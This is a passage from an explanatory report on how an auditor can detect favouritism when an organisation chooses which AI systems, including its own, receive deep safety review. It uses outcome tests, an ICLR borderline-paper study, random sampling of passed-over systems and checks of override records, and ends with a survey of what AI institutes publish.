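*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains that Becker's own version of the test avoids this problem by comparing only the cases that just made the cut. Those cases are hard to find. One method, which *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) applies to defendants awaiting trial, uses each person's estimated chance of release to identify those whom judges only just released. If the organisation's scores are trustworthy, an auditor of AI reviews can use them to find systems just above and just below the cut-off. In the invented table, none of the company's own systems is close to 20 percent, so the auditor would have nothing to compare and should report that instead of using the averages.

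*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) makes such a comparison for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes both accepted and rejected submissions. Reviewers score each paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair decides the close cases. Among 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025, those without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than papers with such an author and the same scores. That gap was not distinguishable from chance under a stricter test, but a 2.8-point gap at the 2026 conference was. The gap was 3.4 points for papers with a public preprint that could have revealed the authors' names, and 0.2 points for papers without one.

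The researchers then followed up both the accepted and the rejected papers. If area chairs had held papers from less famous institutions to a higher standard, those papers should have done better afterwards, for example by gathering more citations. Across 27 such comparisons, covering institution, country and gender, they found no reliable sign of a higher standard. They don't conclude from this that the area chairs were impartial, because an area chair may use an institution's reputation to guess a paper's quality, and the outcome test won't detect this if the guesses are accurate on average.

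An official who trusts a familiar developer, usually correctly, could pass the same test. Whether that counts as favouritism depends on whether the official uses the developer's record as evidence of this system's risk or as a substitute for examining it. The conference study also needed thousands of close decisions to measure a gap of one to three points. With 40 systems a year, an auditor can detect only very large biases.

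### Reviewing a sample of what the company passed over

The strongest check is to have independent reviewers examine some of the systems that the company did not send to deep review, since these are usually still available to test. The auditor should choose the sample at random so that the company can't offer its safest products. This sample tests decisions already made, whereas filling some deep-review places at random during the allocation mainly deters favouritism beforehand.

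The company passed over eight of its own systems. In the honest version above, each has a 5 percent chance of a serious problem, so most likely none of them has one. If the company was protecting itself, several might have one. A random sample can therefore distinguish these two explanations, which the average rates could not do.

The obstacle is reviewer time. Suppose each deep review takes four reviewer-weeks, so the original 17 took 68, and finds a serious problem, if there is one, 60 percent of the time. The table shows the chance that the sample reveals at least one dangerous system among the eight.

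| Own systems sampled | Reviewer-weeks | If 1 of the 8 is dangerous | If 2 are | If 4 are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 15% | 29% | 52% |
| 4 | 16 | 30% | 52% | 80% |
| 8 | 32 | 60% | 84% | 97% |

Two reviews would add about 12 percent to the year's work, which may be all that a small organisation can manage. Even if four of the eight systems were dangerous, the auditor would miss all of them nearly half the time, so two clean reports are weak evidence of fairness. With four reviews a year for three years, the auditor would have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one dangerous system if two of the eight were dangerous each year.

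The auditor can also have outsiders screen all eight systems again and deeply review only the ones they flag. With the screen from the ranking example, which takes half a reviewer-week per system and flags 80 percent of dangerous systems and 20 percent of harmless ones, this would take about 15 reviewer-weeks on average. If two systems were dangerous, this approach would find at least one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for four random deep reviews, which take about as long. But it works only if the new screen makes different mistakes from the company's original one. The auditor still needs random deep reviews to find dangers that no quick test can reveal.

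A serious problem in a passed-over system doesn't prove favouritism either, because honest screeners miss things. The auditor could sample other developers' systems for comparison, but the samples would be tiny. If three of four sampled company systems had serious problems and none of four outside systems did, that result would still occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. Checking the record for what the screeners knew is more useful. If a test had already flagged the problem and someone lowered the score anyway, that one file may be better evidence than any comparison of rates.

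Later incidents provide some of the same information without any new reviews. But a popular product will have more reported incidents than an obscure one that is equally dangerous. The company also hears about failures in its own products first and may not record them.

### Signs that need no statistics

An auditor can look for favouritism by reading the files. Suppose the company overrode its ranking six times during the year, taking four of its own systems off the review list and adding two from competitors. Every override helped the company, but each may have a good reason, so the auditor should check whether the same reasons applied to systems that got no override. If the company dropped its own model because it was "a small change from the previous version", it should also have dropped competitors' models that were small changes.

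Late changes to scores are easy to find if the organisation keeps every version. In the ranking example, a cut from 0.20 to 0.16 removed flagship system A from the selection. If someone made that cut the day after the draft selection circulated, the auditor should look for new evidence dated before the change, such as a test result, and not accept a remark that the first estimate "seemed high" as an explanation.

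Missing reasons matter most when they follow a pattern. If nearly all of the 15 passed-over outside systems have a written explanation and most of the company's eight don't, the staff either took less care over their own products or had reasons they preferred not to write down. The auditor should also check when the reasons were written, because a full set written the week before the audit is weak evidence. Shorter reviews can be another form of leniency. If the two reviews of the company's own systems took one reviewer-week each and the others took four, even the 20 percent selection rate overstates the scrutiny the company's systems received.

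### Which records are public

No AI institute appears to publish a complete allocation record, and what is public mostly concerns systems that did get tested.

| Record | What institutes and developers publish |
|---|---|
| Every system considered | The EU must list models with systemic risk; the British and American institutes give totals of tests, not lists of candidates |
| Scores and who gave them | Apparently nothing from the institutes |
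| Conflicts declared | Some evaluators, such as METR, have a policy of disclosing them in their assessments |
| Decisions | Some tested models by name, but no list of those passed over |
| Overrides and reasons | Apparently nothing from the institutes |
| Reviewer-weeks | Typical lengths for each of the British institute's tiers, and access times for some 2025 models |
| Findings | System cards, some institute reports and summaries of trends |
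| Later incidents | Some reports, without a link to earlier decisions about review |

The UK AI Security Institute had been testing models for about two years before it published its first public analysis of the trends in December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). Trends across models help a government understand what AI can do, but they don't show which models the institute skipped. System cards have the same limitation, since each describes a model that its developer chose to report on. Developers may keep fuller records privately.

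In the United States, NIST says its centre has evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, but its published total also includes unreleased models that it does not name. The named evaluations alone don't show whether the centre tests Chinese models more often or is just more willing to publish those results.

A legislator could get much of the missing information by asking each institute for yearly counts, broken down by developer, of systems considered, systems reviewed, reviewer-weeks spent and overrides in each direction. The institute could publish the counts after a delay of some months and keep the underlying files for an auditor with clearance.
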